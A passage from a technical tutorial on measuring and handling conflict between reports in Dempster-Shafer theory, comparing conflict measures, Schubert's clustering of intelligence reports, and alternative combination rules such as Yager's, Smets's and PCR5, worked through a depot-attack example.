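A high κ is a reason to go back to the reports before using the combined result. Schubert's *Managing Inconsistent Intelligence* calls inconsistency an "alarm bell" whatever its cause. But the κ of 0.44 for the depot file does not show which report is responsible or what went wrong. κ can also be high even when the reports agree.

### When κ is too high or too low

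Suppose two colleagues work separately and both assign 0.5 to A, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C. They agree completely, but Dempster's rule also multiplies one colleague's mass on A by the other's masses on B and C, so

κ = 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62.

A third colleague with the same opinion would raise κ to 0.84. Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, calls this "auto-conflict". It arises because each assignment divides its mass among answers that exclude one another. A simple support assignment has no auto-conflict, because it puts mass only on one subset and the whole frame, which overlap. The depot's 0.44 therefore comes entirely from disagreement between the reports.

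Even with simple support, κ tends to rise with the number of reports. One report naming B and one naming C, each with a mass of 0.2, give a κ of 0.04, but ten of each give 0.80. A threshold suited to two reports is therefore much too low for twenty.

κ can also miss a contradiction. If three reports say "not A", "not B" and "not C", with a mass of 0.8 each, any two of them are compatible and have a κ of 0. All three together rule out every answer, and κ is 0.8³ = 0.51. Daniel and Kratochvíl (2021), in *Hidden Conflicts of Belief Functions*, study conflicts that exist although κ is zero. An analyst who compares reports only in pairs will not find this one.

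### Other measures of conflict

One alternative is to measure how far apart two assignments are. The usual distance, which Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues published in 2001, is

d = √(½ Σ δ(X) δ(Y) |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|), summing over all non-empty X and Y,

where δ(X) = m₁(X) − m₂(X). The fraction makes "A or B" closer to "B" than to "C". Identical assignments have a distance of zero, as they should, but a report and a vacuous assignment do not. Report 1 is 0.40 away from total ignorance, although ignorance contradicts nothing.

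In 2006 Weiru Liu proposed using κ together with a second number. Sharing each mass equally among the members of its subset turns each assignment into probabilities, and the second number is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assignments give to the same set of answers. For the two colleagues above, κ is 0.62 but the second number is 0, which shows that they agree.

Daniel, in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount*, objects to Liu's pair of measures because combining two inadequate measures does not produce an adequate one. If one source gives A 0.9 and B 0.1 and another gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, both favour A, yet Liu's two measures score the conflict between them at 0.46 and 0.35. Daniel separates the conflict within an assignment from the conflict between assignments. The conflict within an assignment is 1 minus the plausibility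 of its most plausible answer, which comes to 0.5 for each of the two colleagues. To measure the conflict between assignments, he rescales each source's plausibilities for the single answers to sum to 1. He then takes only the answers that one source puts above an equal share and the other below it, adds up half the difference between the sources on each, and caps the total at κ.

Destercke and Burger apply the plausibility measure to the combined result before normalisation. For the whole depot file, this gives A, B and C plausibilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.12, so the "strong conflict" is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) explains why this measure can be more informative than κ. Two files may have the same κ even though one is less consistent, because its remaining mass is split between A and B while the other's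 is all on A.

The newest measure is the "chaos-conflict" from *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*. It starts from the association between two assignments,

k₁₂ = Σ [m₁(X) m₂(Y) / (|X| |Y|)] × 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|), summing over all non-empty X and Y,

and then computes

1 − k₁₂ / (1 − k₁₂ + k₁₁ k₂₂).

Dividing by |X| and |Y| lowers the association when masses are on large subsets, so the measure penalizes vagueness as well as conflict. The table compares all these measures.

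| Measure | Same 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 twice | Two vacuous reports | Reports 1 and 2 | Reports 2 and 3 | Reports 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Distance | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Liu's second number | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Strong conflict | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Daniel's conflict between reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Chaos-conflict | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

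Only Daniel's measure gives zero in all three columns where the sources don't contradict each other. Reports 1 and 2 are fully compatible, yet the distance between them is not much smaller than the distance between reports 2 and 3. The chaos-conflict is the least suitable for this purpose, because two sources who know nothing score almost as high as two who name different groups. Its inventors use it as one part of a program for classifying data, which had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 85.78 out of 100 on 16 datasets. That is weak support for the measure itself, since they found that weighting sources by their past performance contributed most.

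Martin tried to fix the distance by multiplying it by the share of focal elements in one report that do not lie inside those of the other. Conflict with a vacuous report is then zero. But if one source is certain of "A or B" and another of "B or C", the new measure gives a conflict of 0.82, although both sources are right if B did it.

Martin says there is no consensus on which measure to use. Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Martin requires identical assignments to score zero, but Destercke and Burger do not. κ meets all of Destercke and Burger's requirements, including that making a report vaguer must never increase the conflict and that splitting an answer into finer ones must not change it. For a file of simple support assignments like the depot's, κ is good enough. If some assignments look more like probability distributions, the analyst should also combine each one with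 itself to see how much of κ is auto-conflict.

### Leaving out one report at a time

To find out where the conflict comes from, the analyst can remove each report in turn and recompute κ. Let c be the conflict in the whole file and c* the conflict that remains without a given report. Schubert turns the fall from c to c* into a mass on the proposition that the report does not belong with the others:

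m = (c − c*) / (1 − c*).

In *Cluster-based Specification Techniques in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Schubert derives the formula from a consistency requirement. The conflict c is evidence that at least one report in the file is out of place. The analyst should reach the same belief by combining the evidence that the removed report is out of place (m) with the evidence that some other report is (c*). The formula for agreeing witnesses then gives c = c* + m(1 − c*), and solving for m gives the formula above.

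| Report left out | Remaining conflict c* | Evidence that the report does not belong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.14/0.70 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.09/0.65 = 0.14 |

Each number in the last column is also the κ at the final step when the analyst combines that report last.

Report 3 is clearly the odd one out because two other reports point away from C, but it may still be right. If the guard and the source of report 2 had both heard the same rumour about B, the evidence against report 3 would be just that one rumour, but the test would still single out report 3. The test also depends on the masses, so an honest witness with a high mass can look worse than a careless one with a low mass.

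The next step is to see how much the conclusion depends on the suspect report. Halving the report's mass from 0.5 to 0.25 has the following effect.

| | Report 3 at 0.5 | Report 3 at 0.25 | No report 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| κ | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0 |
| B: Bel, Pl | 0.536, 0.893 | 0.577, 0.962 | 0.600, 1 |
| C: Bel, Pl | 0.107, 0.214 | 0.038, 0.154 | 0, 0.120 |

The conflict halves and the belief in C falls by almost two thirds, but the belief in B rises by only 0.04. The analyst therefore needs to settle how good report 3 is if the decision depends on whether C can be ruled out, but not if it depends on whether B is the leading suspect.

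This is a reasonable way to test the result, but she should not keep the halved mass just because report 3 disagrees with the others. Dempster's rule has already lowered the probability that source 3 is reliable from 0.5 to 0.11 because of that disagreement, so discounting the report for it as well would count it twice. Schubert does discount reports in this way. If there was certainly only one attack, his method would multiply the mass of report 3 by 1 − 0.44, which leaves 0.28. Martin likewise suggests estimating a source's reliability from its conflict with the other sources when it has no track record. Both methods favour the majority, which may be wrong. It is better to ask where source 3 was that night and lower the mass only if the answer gives a reason to.

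### Four causes to check

Duplicates should be removed first, because they inflate κ. Entering report 2 twice raises its conflict with report 3 from 0.30 to 0.42. Any conflict that remains has four main possible causes.

| Cause | Sign | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliable source | Removing one report removes most of the conflict, and the same source stands alone in other files | The source's access, motives and past reports |
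| Incomplete frame | The reports together exclude every answer, and removing any one of them ends the conflict | Whether another group could have done it |
| Overconfident masses | Reports with high masses contradict each other too often, whoever they come from | The same sources' reports on solved cases |
| Different events | The reports fall into groups that are consistent within themselves | Times, places and other details |

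A source who disagrees with all the others in one file gives only weak evidence against himself, since the first person to report the truth may also disagree with everyone else. The evidence is stronger if he also disagreed with all the others in earlier files where the answer later became known.

The three reports "not A", "not B" and "not C" show the kind of conflict an incomplete frame can produce. Removing any one of them lowers κ from 0.51 to 0, so Schubert's formula gives each report 0.51 and does not single one out. All three reports would be true if a fourth group, D, had attacked the depot. The pattern does not prove that D exists, since one of the sources could be mistaken, but it is a good reason to look for groups outside the frame. An incomplete frame is harder to detect when sources name groups instead of excluding them. If D attacked the depot and two sources wrongly named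 B and C, the reports would look the same as if one of those sources were right.

The analyst can check for overconfidence by counting how often pairs of sources contradict each other. If 0.9 is the right mass for each of two independent sources, both are reliable 81% of the time, and two reliable sources cannot contradict each other. So at most 19% of such pairs should contain a contradiction. If a third of them do, the masses are too high on average, even if no single source stands out. The remedy is to lower the masses for the whole class of reports, not just in the file where the problem appeared.

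### Reports about different events

Schubert illustrates the fourth cause with burglaries at two bakers' shops, at One and Two Baker Street. One witness says the burglar at One Baker Street was probably brown-haired (mass 0.8). An anonymous witness says the burglar "at Baker Street" might have been red-haired (mass 0.4). If both witnesses mean the same burglary, the conflict between their reports is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Schubert treats this number as the probability that they mean different burglaries.

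He developed the idea, which he credits to Lowrance and Garvey, at Sweden's National Defence Research Establishment for analysts who track submarines. Their reports give a time and place, a probability that the report is true, and sometimes a speed, direction or type of submarine. The reports don't specify which submarine they refer to, and nobody knows how many there are. Two reports conflict if a single submarine would have had to travel implausibly fast to reach both positions, or if sensors between them detected nothing.

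The task is to sort the reports into groups, one for each submarine. Conflict within a group counts against the grouping, while conflict between groups does not matter, because different submarines can be in different places. If cᵢ is the conflict within group i, Schubert gives a mass of cᵢ to "this grouping is wrong". Combining these masses over all the groups gives what he calls the "metaconflict":

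1 − ∏(1 − cᵢ), multiplying over all groups.

He then chooses the grouping with the lowest metaconflict.

Suppose four reports describe who attacked a depot. Two name A, with masses of 0.8 and 0.6, and two name C, with masses of 0.7 and 0.5. If all four concern one attack, combining each pair gives support of 0.92 for A and 0.85 for C, and the conflict between the pairs is 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.782.

| Grouping | Conflict in each group | Metaconflict |
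| --- | --- | --- |
| All four together | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| A 0.8 and C 0.7; A 0.6 and C 0.5 | 0.56; 0.30 | 0.692 |
| A 0.8 and C 0.5; A 0.6 and C 0.7 | 0.40; 0.42 | 0.652 |
| A 0.8; the other three | 0; 0.51 | 0.510 |
| A 0.8 and A 0.6; C 0.7 and C 0.5 | 0; 0 | 0 |

The best grouping has A attacking one depot and C attacking another. Putting each of the four reports in its own group would also give zero conflict, because a report with simple support cannot conflict with itself. The criterion alone therefore does not penalize adding more events.

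Schubert therefore adds a factor for what the analyst already believes about the number of events. If c₀ is the probability she gives to all the other numbers, the metaconflict becomes

1 − (1 − c₀) ∏(1 − cᵢ).

Suppose the analyst gives a probability of p that there was one attack and 1 − p that there were two. Putting the reports in one group then scores 1 − 0.218p, and splitting them into two groups scores p. The lower score is better, so two groups are better unless p is above 0.82. The same calculation for the three depot reports, with report 3 in a group of its own, gives a threshold of 0.64. An analyst who is less than 64% sure that all three reports concern the same attack should therefore treat report 3 as being about something else, at least until she has checked its date and place.

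In practice, people may not have such probabilities. *Managing Inconsistent Intelligence* describes a simpler procedure that sets a limit on the conflict within a group. The program sorts the reports twice, once with the current number of groups and once with one fewer. If every group in the smaller set stays under the limit, the program uses that set. If some group in the larger set exceeds the limit, it adds a group for the next run. A European defence company found its limit by experiment, measuring how much conflict arose when only one event was taking place.

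The leave-one-out formula also comes from this work. Taking a report out of its group gives evidence that it did not belong there, and putting it into another group raises that group's conflict, which is evidence against placing it there. In the four-report case, a fifth report that assigns a mass of 0.4 to A causes no conflict in A's group and a conflict of 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 in C's, so its plausibility is 1 for A's group and 0.66 for C's. Schubert uses a report in every group where it could belong, but discounts it in each according to its "credibility" there, the square of its plausibility for that group divided by the sum of its plausibilities for all groups. If there were certainly two attacks, the fifth report's credibility is 1/1.66 = 0.60 for A's group and 0.66²/1.66 = 0.26 for C's.

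### Sorting thousands of reports

Ten reports can be grouped in 115,975 ways, so trying every grouping soon becomes impossible as reports are added. Schubert's first program moved one report at a time and kept any change that lowered the metaconflict. It could stop at a grouping that no single move improved, even if a better one existed, and it became extremely slow as the number of reports grew.

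Bengtsson and Schubert, in *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory*, use a faster method from the physics of magnets. Minimising the metaconflict is equivalent to minimising the sum of −ln(1 − cᵢ) over all groups, where cᵢ is the conflict within group i. They replace each group's term with a sum over pairs of reports. Two reports with masses s₁ and s₂ on incompatible subsets add −ln(1 − s₁s₂) to this sum if they are in the same group.

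Each report starts with a nearly equal share in every group. The program then repeatedly sets each report's share in a group proportional to e^(−H/T). Here H is mainly the penalty from the reports now in that group, weighted by their own shares, and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers in steps of, for example, 10%. While T is high, the penalties have little effect on the shares. As T falls, each report's shares move towards 1 in one group and 0 in the others.

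The sum over pairs is only an approximation. For the four reports about A and C in one group, it gives a conflict of 0.89 instead of 0.78. It can also be too low. No pair of the reports "not A", "not B" and "not C" has a penalty, so the program would leave all three together.

Bengtsson and Schubert tested the method on artificial files. Each file had one report for every non-empty subset of the frame, with random masses, and as many groups as answers. The times below are averages over ten files, except for the estimate.

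| Reports | Groups | New method | Earlier neural network | Moving one report at a time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 5 | 0.46 s | 30 s | 1.9 s |
| 63 | 6 | 1.9 s | 109 s | 288 s |
| 127 | 7 | 8.8 s | 618 s | 76 days (estimate) |
| 2,047 | 11 | 6,630 s | not run | not run |

These times are from a 150 MHz computer, so the comparison between methods matters more than the absolute times. For N reports, the running time grows roughly as N² log² N.

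Every test file had at least one grouping without any conflict. With up to eight groups, the new method found one in at least half of the runs. With eleven groups, the median metaconflict was 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Bengtsson and Schubert argue that the conflict per report is a fairer measure, and its median was only 0.0024. Both figures correspond to a conflict of about 0.44 in each group. This is the same as in the depot file, but each group had about 186 reports instead of three, so the result is good for such a large file.

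The tests measured only the remaining conflict. They could not measure whether reports were grouped with the right event, because the artificial reports did not describe any events. Each file could also be grouped without conflict in several ways. A report of "1 or 2", for example, fits equally well with reports of "1" and reports of "2", so even zero remaining conflict would not show that the program had put it in the right place.

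### Why agreement does not show that reports belong together

Schubert's *Clustering belief functions based on attracting and conflicting metalevel evidence* describes a conflict of zero as "no indication at all". If B attacked two depots, the reports on the two attacks would both name B and would not conflict. Combining their masses of, say, 0.6 and 0.5 would give a belief of 0.8 that B attacked the first depot, although only one of the reports was about that attack. This mistake is harder to notice than a contradiction because κ stays at zero.

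Evidence that reports belong together must come from another source. In Schubert's example, the vehicles in two sightings seem to be from different units until intercepted radio traffic shows that they are in contact. He gives each such link between two reports its own mass. The support for a group is the probability that every report in it is included in at least one link that holds. If reports 1 and 2 have a link of 0.8 and reports 2 and 3 have a link of 0.5, the support for grouping all three is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. He then looks for the grouping that best balances the links against the conflicts.

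The formula can give full support to a group of reports that are linked only in separate pairs. If reports 1 and 2 are certain to be linked, and so are reports 3 and 4, it fully supports a group of all four, although nothing connects the first pair to the second. An analyst should therefore check that the links form a single chain.

Knowing how forces are organised can also help. Schubert's *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering* describes a program that first sorts the reports into groups by their conflicts and keeps the most credible ones in each group as its core. It compares each core with templates that list how many vehicles of each type a unit has, picks the best match, and sorts the remaining reports again. If a platoon has three tanks and the core already contains three, a report of a fourth tank counts against that group,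 even if it contradicts none of the other reports. The extra work raises the computing time from about N² log² N to N³ log² N, and the method needs templates that match the enemy's current organisation.

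## Choosing another way to combine conflicting reports

Critics of Dempster's rule have proposed many other ways to handle the conflicting mass it discards. Each is reasonable only for some kinds of sources, so choosing a rule means making a claim about the sources.

### One formula for many rules

Let r(X) be the total product mass whose intersection is X, before any rescaling. Many of the rules then have the form

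m(X) = r(X) + w(X) κ,

where the weights w(X) sum to 1 and decide where the conflict goes. Toshiyuki Inagaki published a formula of this kind about ten years before Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe found it again, as Smarandache and Dezert note in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence*. Dempster's rule makes the weights proportional to r(X). Other weights give other rules, so there are infinitely many.

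New combination rules are easy to invent. Smarandache and Dezert set each subset's weight to the sources' average mass on it, which puts 0.39 on B in the depot case. Inagaki's version has a parameter that ranges from Dempster's rule to a more cautious one, and the halfway setting puts 0.42 on B. The formula provides no basis for choosing between these two results.

The next table shows the main rules applied to the three depot reports. Where the order matters, reports 1 and 2 come first.

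| Rule | {B} | {A, B} | {C} | {B, C} | Θ | ∅ | Pl(C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Smets | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Yager | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Dubois and Prade, mixed | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.57 |
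| Murphy | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.26 |
| PCR5 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 |

B has more belief than C under every rule except the disjunctive one, which gives no answer. The plausibility of C varies far more from rule to rule. An analyst who only needs a leading suspect can therefore use almost any of these rules, but the choice matters if the analyst wants to rule out C.

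Zadeh's two doctors give the following results.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Remaining mass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on ∅ |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 on Θ |
| Mixed and disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0198 on the other two pairs |
| Plain average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | none |
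| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | none |
| PCR5 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | none |

### Setting the conflict aside

Smets's rule leaves the conflicting mass κ on the empty set, as a sign that the frame may be incomplete. It loses no information, because dividing the other masses by 1 − κ at any later point gives Dempster's result. Pichon and Denœux add that the rule has formal justifications, which many of the alternatives lack.

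The protection works only if someone checks the mass on the empty set. To get probabilities for a decision, users of Smets's model still divide by 1 − κ, and the Defence Science and Technology Group points out that this amounts to returning to a closed world. With Zadeh's masses, the division gives the tumour a probability of 1 again. Users also cannot tell from the mass on the empty set whether a group is missing from the list or a source is wrong, and further reports cannot reduce it.

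Ronald Yager assigned the conflicting mass to the whole frame instead. This assumes that the frame contains the true answer and that a contradiction makes the reports involved worthless without showing which one failed. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a survey for Sandia National Laboratories, call the rule "epistemologically honest" because it does not rescale the evidence.

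Yager's rule loses the information about which suspects the reports disagreed on. Reports 2 and 3 dispute whether the attacker was B or C, and neither mentions A, yet the rule raises the plausibility of A from 0.36 to 0.64. The loss grows with the number of reports. If ten reports name B and ten name C, each with a mass of 0.2, the belief in B is 0.10, half of what a single report would have given, and the whole frame has a mass of 0.81.

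Sulc notes that the mass on the whole frame has two parts, which are worth keeping separate. For the depot, 0.06 is belief the sources left uncommitted, and 0.44 comes from contradictions between sources. More reports might reduce the first part, while the second is a reason to re-examine the reports already on file.

### Keeping the answers in dispute

Didier Dubois and Henri Prade proposed two rules that are easy to confuse. Their **mixed rule** treats both sources as reliable where their statements are compatible. Where the statements conflict, it assumes that one of them is right and assigns the product of their masses to the union of the two subsets. For example, "B" and "C" combine into "B or C". In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, the rule assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion", which is probably what most people would conclude from the two diagnoses.

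Their older **disjunctive rule** takes the union every time, even when the statements agree:

m(X) = Σ m₁(Y) m₂(Z), summing over all Y and Z with Y ∪ Z = X.

The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right. The Defence Science and Technology Group calls it "Dubois and Prade's rule", but Smarandache and Dezert use that name for the mixed rule, so an analyst should check the formula before comparing published results. The two rules give the same result on Zadeh's example. Every mass there is on a single answer, so any two statements either agree or contradict each other, and the rules treat both cases the same way.

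The rules give different results on the depot reports. Under the disjunctive rule, reports 1 and 2 give 0.42 on {A, B} and 0.58 on Θ, and the belief in B falls from 0.6 to zero because the second source was less specific. Adding report 3 leaves all the mass on Θ. The union of Θ with any set is Θ, so any mass a source assigns to Θ stays there, and a single completely ignorant source puts all the combined mass on Θ regardless of the other reports.

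Part of the trouble is that the depot masses already include doubt about the sources. The disjunctive rule also allows for unreliable sources, so it should be applied to the undiscounted reports. If source 2 says "B" and source 3 says "C", and at least one of them is right, then "B or C" gets a mass of 1.

### Sharing the conflict out

Averaging adds up the masses on each subset and divides by the number of reports, rather than multiplying masses. Tammet and colleagues showed that this is correct when exactly one report applies and nobody knows which. Averaging never lets reports reinforce one another, so two independent sources who each put 0.6 on B leave B at 0.6. A source who knows nothing also pulls the result towards ignorance. According to Sentz and Ferson, Shafer suggested in 1976 that an analyst with highly conflicting reports could discount each one and then average them.

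Smarandache and Dezert describe Catherine Murphy's rule as this plain average. Her 2000 paper also combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, one time fewer than the number of reports, so that agreement between reports counts again. But this treats the average as if several independent sources had each reported it, when none did. Reports 1 and 2 do not conflict, since "A or B" is fully compatible with "B", yet under Murphy's rule adding the guard's "A or B" lowers the belief in B from 0.6 to 0.51.

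**Proportional conflict redistribution**, or PCR, returns each conflicting product to the subsets that caused it, in proportion to their masses. Dezert and Smarandache developed the version called PCR5. For two sources, if m₁(Y) and m₂(Z) clash, Y gets back

m₁(Y) m₂(Z) × m₁(Y) / (m₁(Y) + m₂(Z)),

and Z gets the rest. In Zadeh's case the product for meningitis and concussion is 0.9801, and each diagnosis recovers half of it. The product for meningitis and a tumour is 0.0099, of which the tumour recovers only 1%.

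PCR5 assumes that when two claims conflict, the stronger one is more likely to be right. That may be true for well-calibrated sensors, but an informant can get a larger share of the conflicting mass just by sounding more certain. PCR5 also weakens established facts. Suppose the analyst proves that C's fighters were elsewhere, which puts a mass of 1 on {A, B}, and combines this with report 3. Dempster's rule eliminates C, but PCR5 returns a third of the conflicting 0.5 to C, leaving a belief of 0.17 in a group that could not have done it.

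PCR6, a variant of PCR5 by Arnaud Martin and Christophe Osswald, differs from it when there are three or more sources. Suppose two sources name B with masses of 0.6 and 0.5, and a third names C with 0.5. The product of the three masses is 0.15. PCR5 multiplies the two masses on B before comparing them with the mass on C, so B recovers 0.056 of the product and C recovers 0.094, even though two sources name B. PCR6 adds the two masses instead, so B recovers 0.103. Smarandache, Dezert and Martin (2014), in *Comments on the paper "An alternative combination rule for evidential reasoning"*, defend PCR6 against a charge that it distributes the conflict wrongly. PCR6 seems clearly preferable for a file with several sources.

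### When the order of the reports matters

Dempster's rule, Smets's rule and the disjunctive rule give the same result whatever order the reports are combined in. The other rules generally do not, except for an average taken over the whole file at once. For example, the result of applying Yager's rule to the depot reports depends on their order.

| Combined first | Added last | {B} | {A, B} | {C} | Θ |
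| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

If reports 2 and 3 are combined first, their conflict of 0.30 goes to the whole frame. It is then treated as ordinary ignorance, and the guard's report moves 70% of it to {A, B}. If the guard's report came earlier, the full 0.30 stays on the whole frame. The belief in B can therefore be 0.30 or 0.51, depending on which message reached the office last.

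Under the mixed rule, the belief in B also varies between 0.30 and 0.51. Under PCR5, the belief in C is 0.29 if report 3 comes last and 0.18 if report 1 comes last.

Yager thought that order should sometimes matter, for instance when new information updates an older assessment. That may suit a moving target, but the depot reports all concern one past night. Sentz and Ferson describe how Yager's method can avoid depending on order. The analyst keeps the conflict on the empty set, as Smets does, until every report has been combined, and then moves it to the whole frame. This gives the first row of the table in any order. The analyst has to store the masses from before the move, because afterwards the mass on Θ no longer shows how much of it was conflict.

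Dezert and Tchamova (2023), in *On Kenn's Rule of Combination Applied to Breast Cancer Precision Therapy*, used a simple counterexample to prove that a new rule's result depends on the order in which sources of evidence are combined, although its inventors had claimed otherwise. The results of the method built on the rule depended heavily on this arbitrary order, so Dezert and Tchamova doubt the method's value for choosing treatments.

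How much the order of combination matters depends on how much the reports conflict. Sulc tried every order of the three assessments in his image classifier. The output masses differed by a total of 0.002 and no picture changed class, but the average conflict was only 0.022. The first two rows above, where κ is 0.44, differ by a total of 0.42.

### Changing the rule or changing the model

Rolf Haenni objected to replacing Dempster's rule at all. When Lefevre and his colleagues published their general formula in 2002, he asked in the same journal whether the alternatives to the rule were real alternatives. In his view, a strange result shows that the analyst has described the sources wrongly and should correct the description and keep the rule. He had already taken this position in the 1999 mailing-list exchange. Kathryn Laskey wrote there that when she got nonsensical answers, she went back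 to her model to find out where they came from, and Haenni agreed completely.

In Zadeh's example, suppose the analyst believes that at least one doctor is right but does not know which. She can enlarge the frame to include which doctors are right. The first doctor's 0.99 then goes on "meningitis, or doctor 1 is wrong", and the second doctor's on "concussion, or doctor 2 is wrong". A third assignment puts a mass of 1 on "at least one doctor is right". Dempster's rule combines these without conflict and puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", as the disjunctive rule does. *Zadeh Example*, a demonstration for the statistics language R that cites Haenni's 2005 paper, ends with the same plausibilities, 0.99 each for meningitis and concussion and about 0.02 for a tumour.

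An explicit model can also do better than a ready-made rule. Suppose the analyst learns that exactly one of sources 2 and 3 is reliable. Before she learned this, the probability that only source 2 was reliable was 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability that only source 3 was reliable was 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.6 in B and 0.4 in C. The disjunctive rule would give 0.30 to "B or C" and zero belief in B or C individually.

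Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe (2002), in *Reply to the Comments of R. Haenni*, concede that the result of their formula depends on the order in which reports are combined. They ask where the discount rates for a corrected model would come from. Their own method also needs outside information, but to set one weight for each subset of the frame, whereas discounting needs one rate for each source. They prove that suitable weights can reproduce the effect of discounting, and report that tuning the weights significantly improved classification in a pattern recognition problem.

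Lefevre and colleagues also dispute the meaning of Haenni's model. It requires probabilities for the state of the source that somebody could use to bet on whether the source is reliable. In Smets's theory such a bet makes no sense, because people have beliefs only about the question and the hidden states are a mathematical device. Lefevre and colleagues compare the two theories to the flow of water and of electricity, which obey the same equations but are different things.

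Their question about discount rates is fair, and it applies at least as strongly to the weights. The depot frame has eight subsets, counting the empty one, so it needs eight weights, compared with three discount rates. A laboratory with thousands of labelled examples can fit eight numbers, but an analyst with 20 solved cases can't. She can, however, find out whether the guard had a clear view. The reliability of a human source is also an ordinary thing to bet on. Haenni's argument is stronger here, as long as the analyst can find out what went wrong. When she can't, she has no corrected model to replace the old one, so using a cautious rule is more honest than inventing a discount rate.

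### What comparative tests have found

The Defence Science and Technology Group compared five rules on invented sensor readings. In the earlier example of friendly, hostile and neutral platforms, the mass on "friendly, type 1" was 0.75 under Dempster's rule, 0.59 under Inagaki's halfway setting and 0.42 under Yager's. There was no true answer to check the results against, so the comparison shows only how much they differ.

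Most tests with known answers come from machine learning. In *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used eight public datasets, including wines, irises and medical records. They treated each measurement as a source and combined the sources to classify each case. They ran five-fold cross-validation 100 times and repeated the test after adding random noise to the data.

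| Method | Accuracy, clean data | Accuracy, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier classifier using Dempster's rule | 85.1% | 70.9% |
| Murphy's rule | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| Their method: new masses, discounting, Dempster's rule | 87.3% | 73.7% |
| Support vector machine (a standard classifier) | 87.0% | 72.6% |

Murphy's rule, designed for conflicting evidence, did slightly worse than Dempster's. The best result came from keeping Dempster's rule and improving the masses it combines. In the new masses, a measurement that fits a class badly counts as evidence for "not this class". This change alone cut the conflict by 40–51% on clean data and 60–74% on noisy data. Even without discounting, the new masses gave an accuracy of 87.0%. These results support Haenni's advice, though the best result was only slightly better than an ordinary classifier's.

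In *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2026) split the features of three datasets into three overlapping groups, trained a simple classifier on each group and combined the outputs. Over five such set-ups, the average accuracy was 90.7% for the unnormalised product that Smets uses, 89.3% for a majority vote and 81.4% for the cautious rule. Their own two rules, which they could tune to the data, reached 91.8% and 91.9%. Their lead of about one point over the unnormalised product is small compared with the variation between runs, which was often two to four points.

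The cautious rule is not defined for the classifiers' outputs, which were ordinary probabilities with no mass on the whole frame. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle two informants who share a source, which is the kind of overlap it is meant for.

In a 2026 experiment, Sulc compared Yager's rule with Dempster's inside a neural network. Both were 94.3% accurate on ordinary pictures. Dempster's rule becomes numerically unstable near total conflict, but Sulc proves that under Yager's rule a small change in an input mass never changes an output mass by a larger amount. With the artificial limit on 1 − κ in place, Dempster's rule was nevertheless better at recognising pictures unlike any in the training data, scoring 0.91 against 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

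Yager's rule is stable, but it can leave an analyst with little information. For the two informants who put 0.9999 on A and 0.9999 on B, lowering the figure for B to 0.999 raises the belief in A only from 0.0001 to 0.001, but almost all the mass is on the whole frame either way.

None of these tests used real intelligence reports. Their sources were measurements or classifiers, with hundreds of cases to learn from and no motive to deceive. The tests are no evidence that a different rule would produce good results from a file of poor reports.

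### Matching the rule to the cause

In *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, El-Mahassni (2019) offers a three-question procedure for analysts who combine readings from sensors that detect cyber attacks.

1. Could the true answer be missing from the frame? If so, use Smets's rule.
2. If not, is at least one report unreliable? If so, use the disjunctive rule, which he calls Dubois and Prade's.
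3. If not, does part of one report contradict part of another? If so, use Yager's rule, and otherwise Dempster's.

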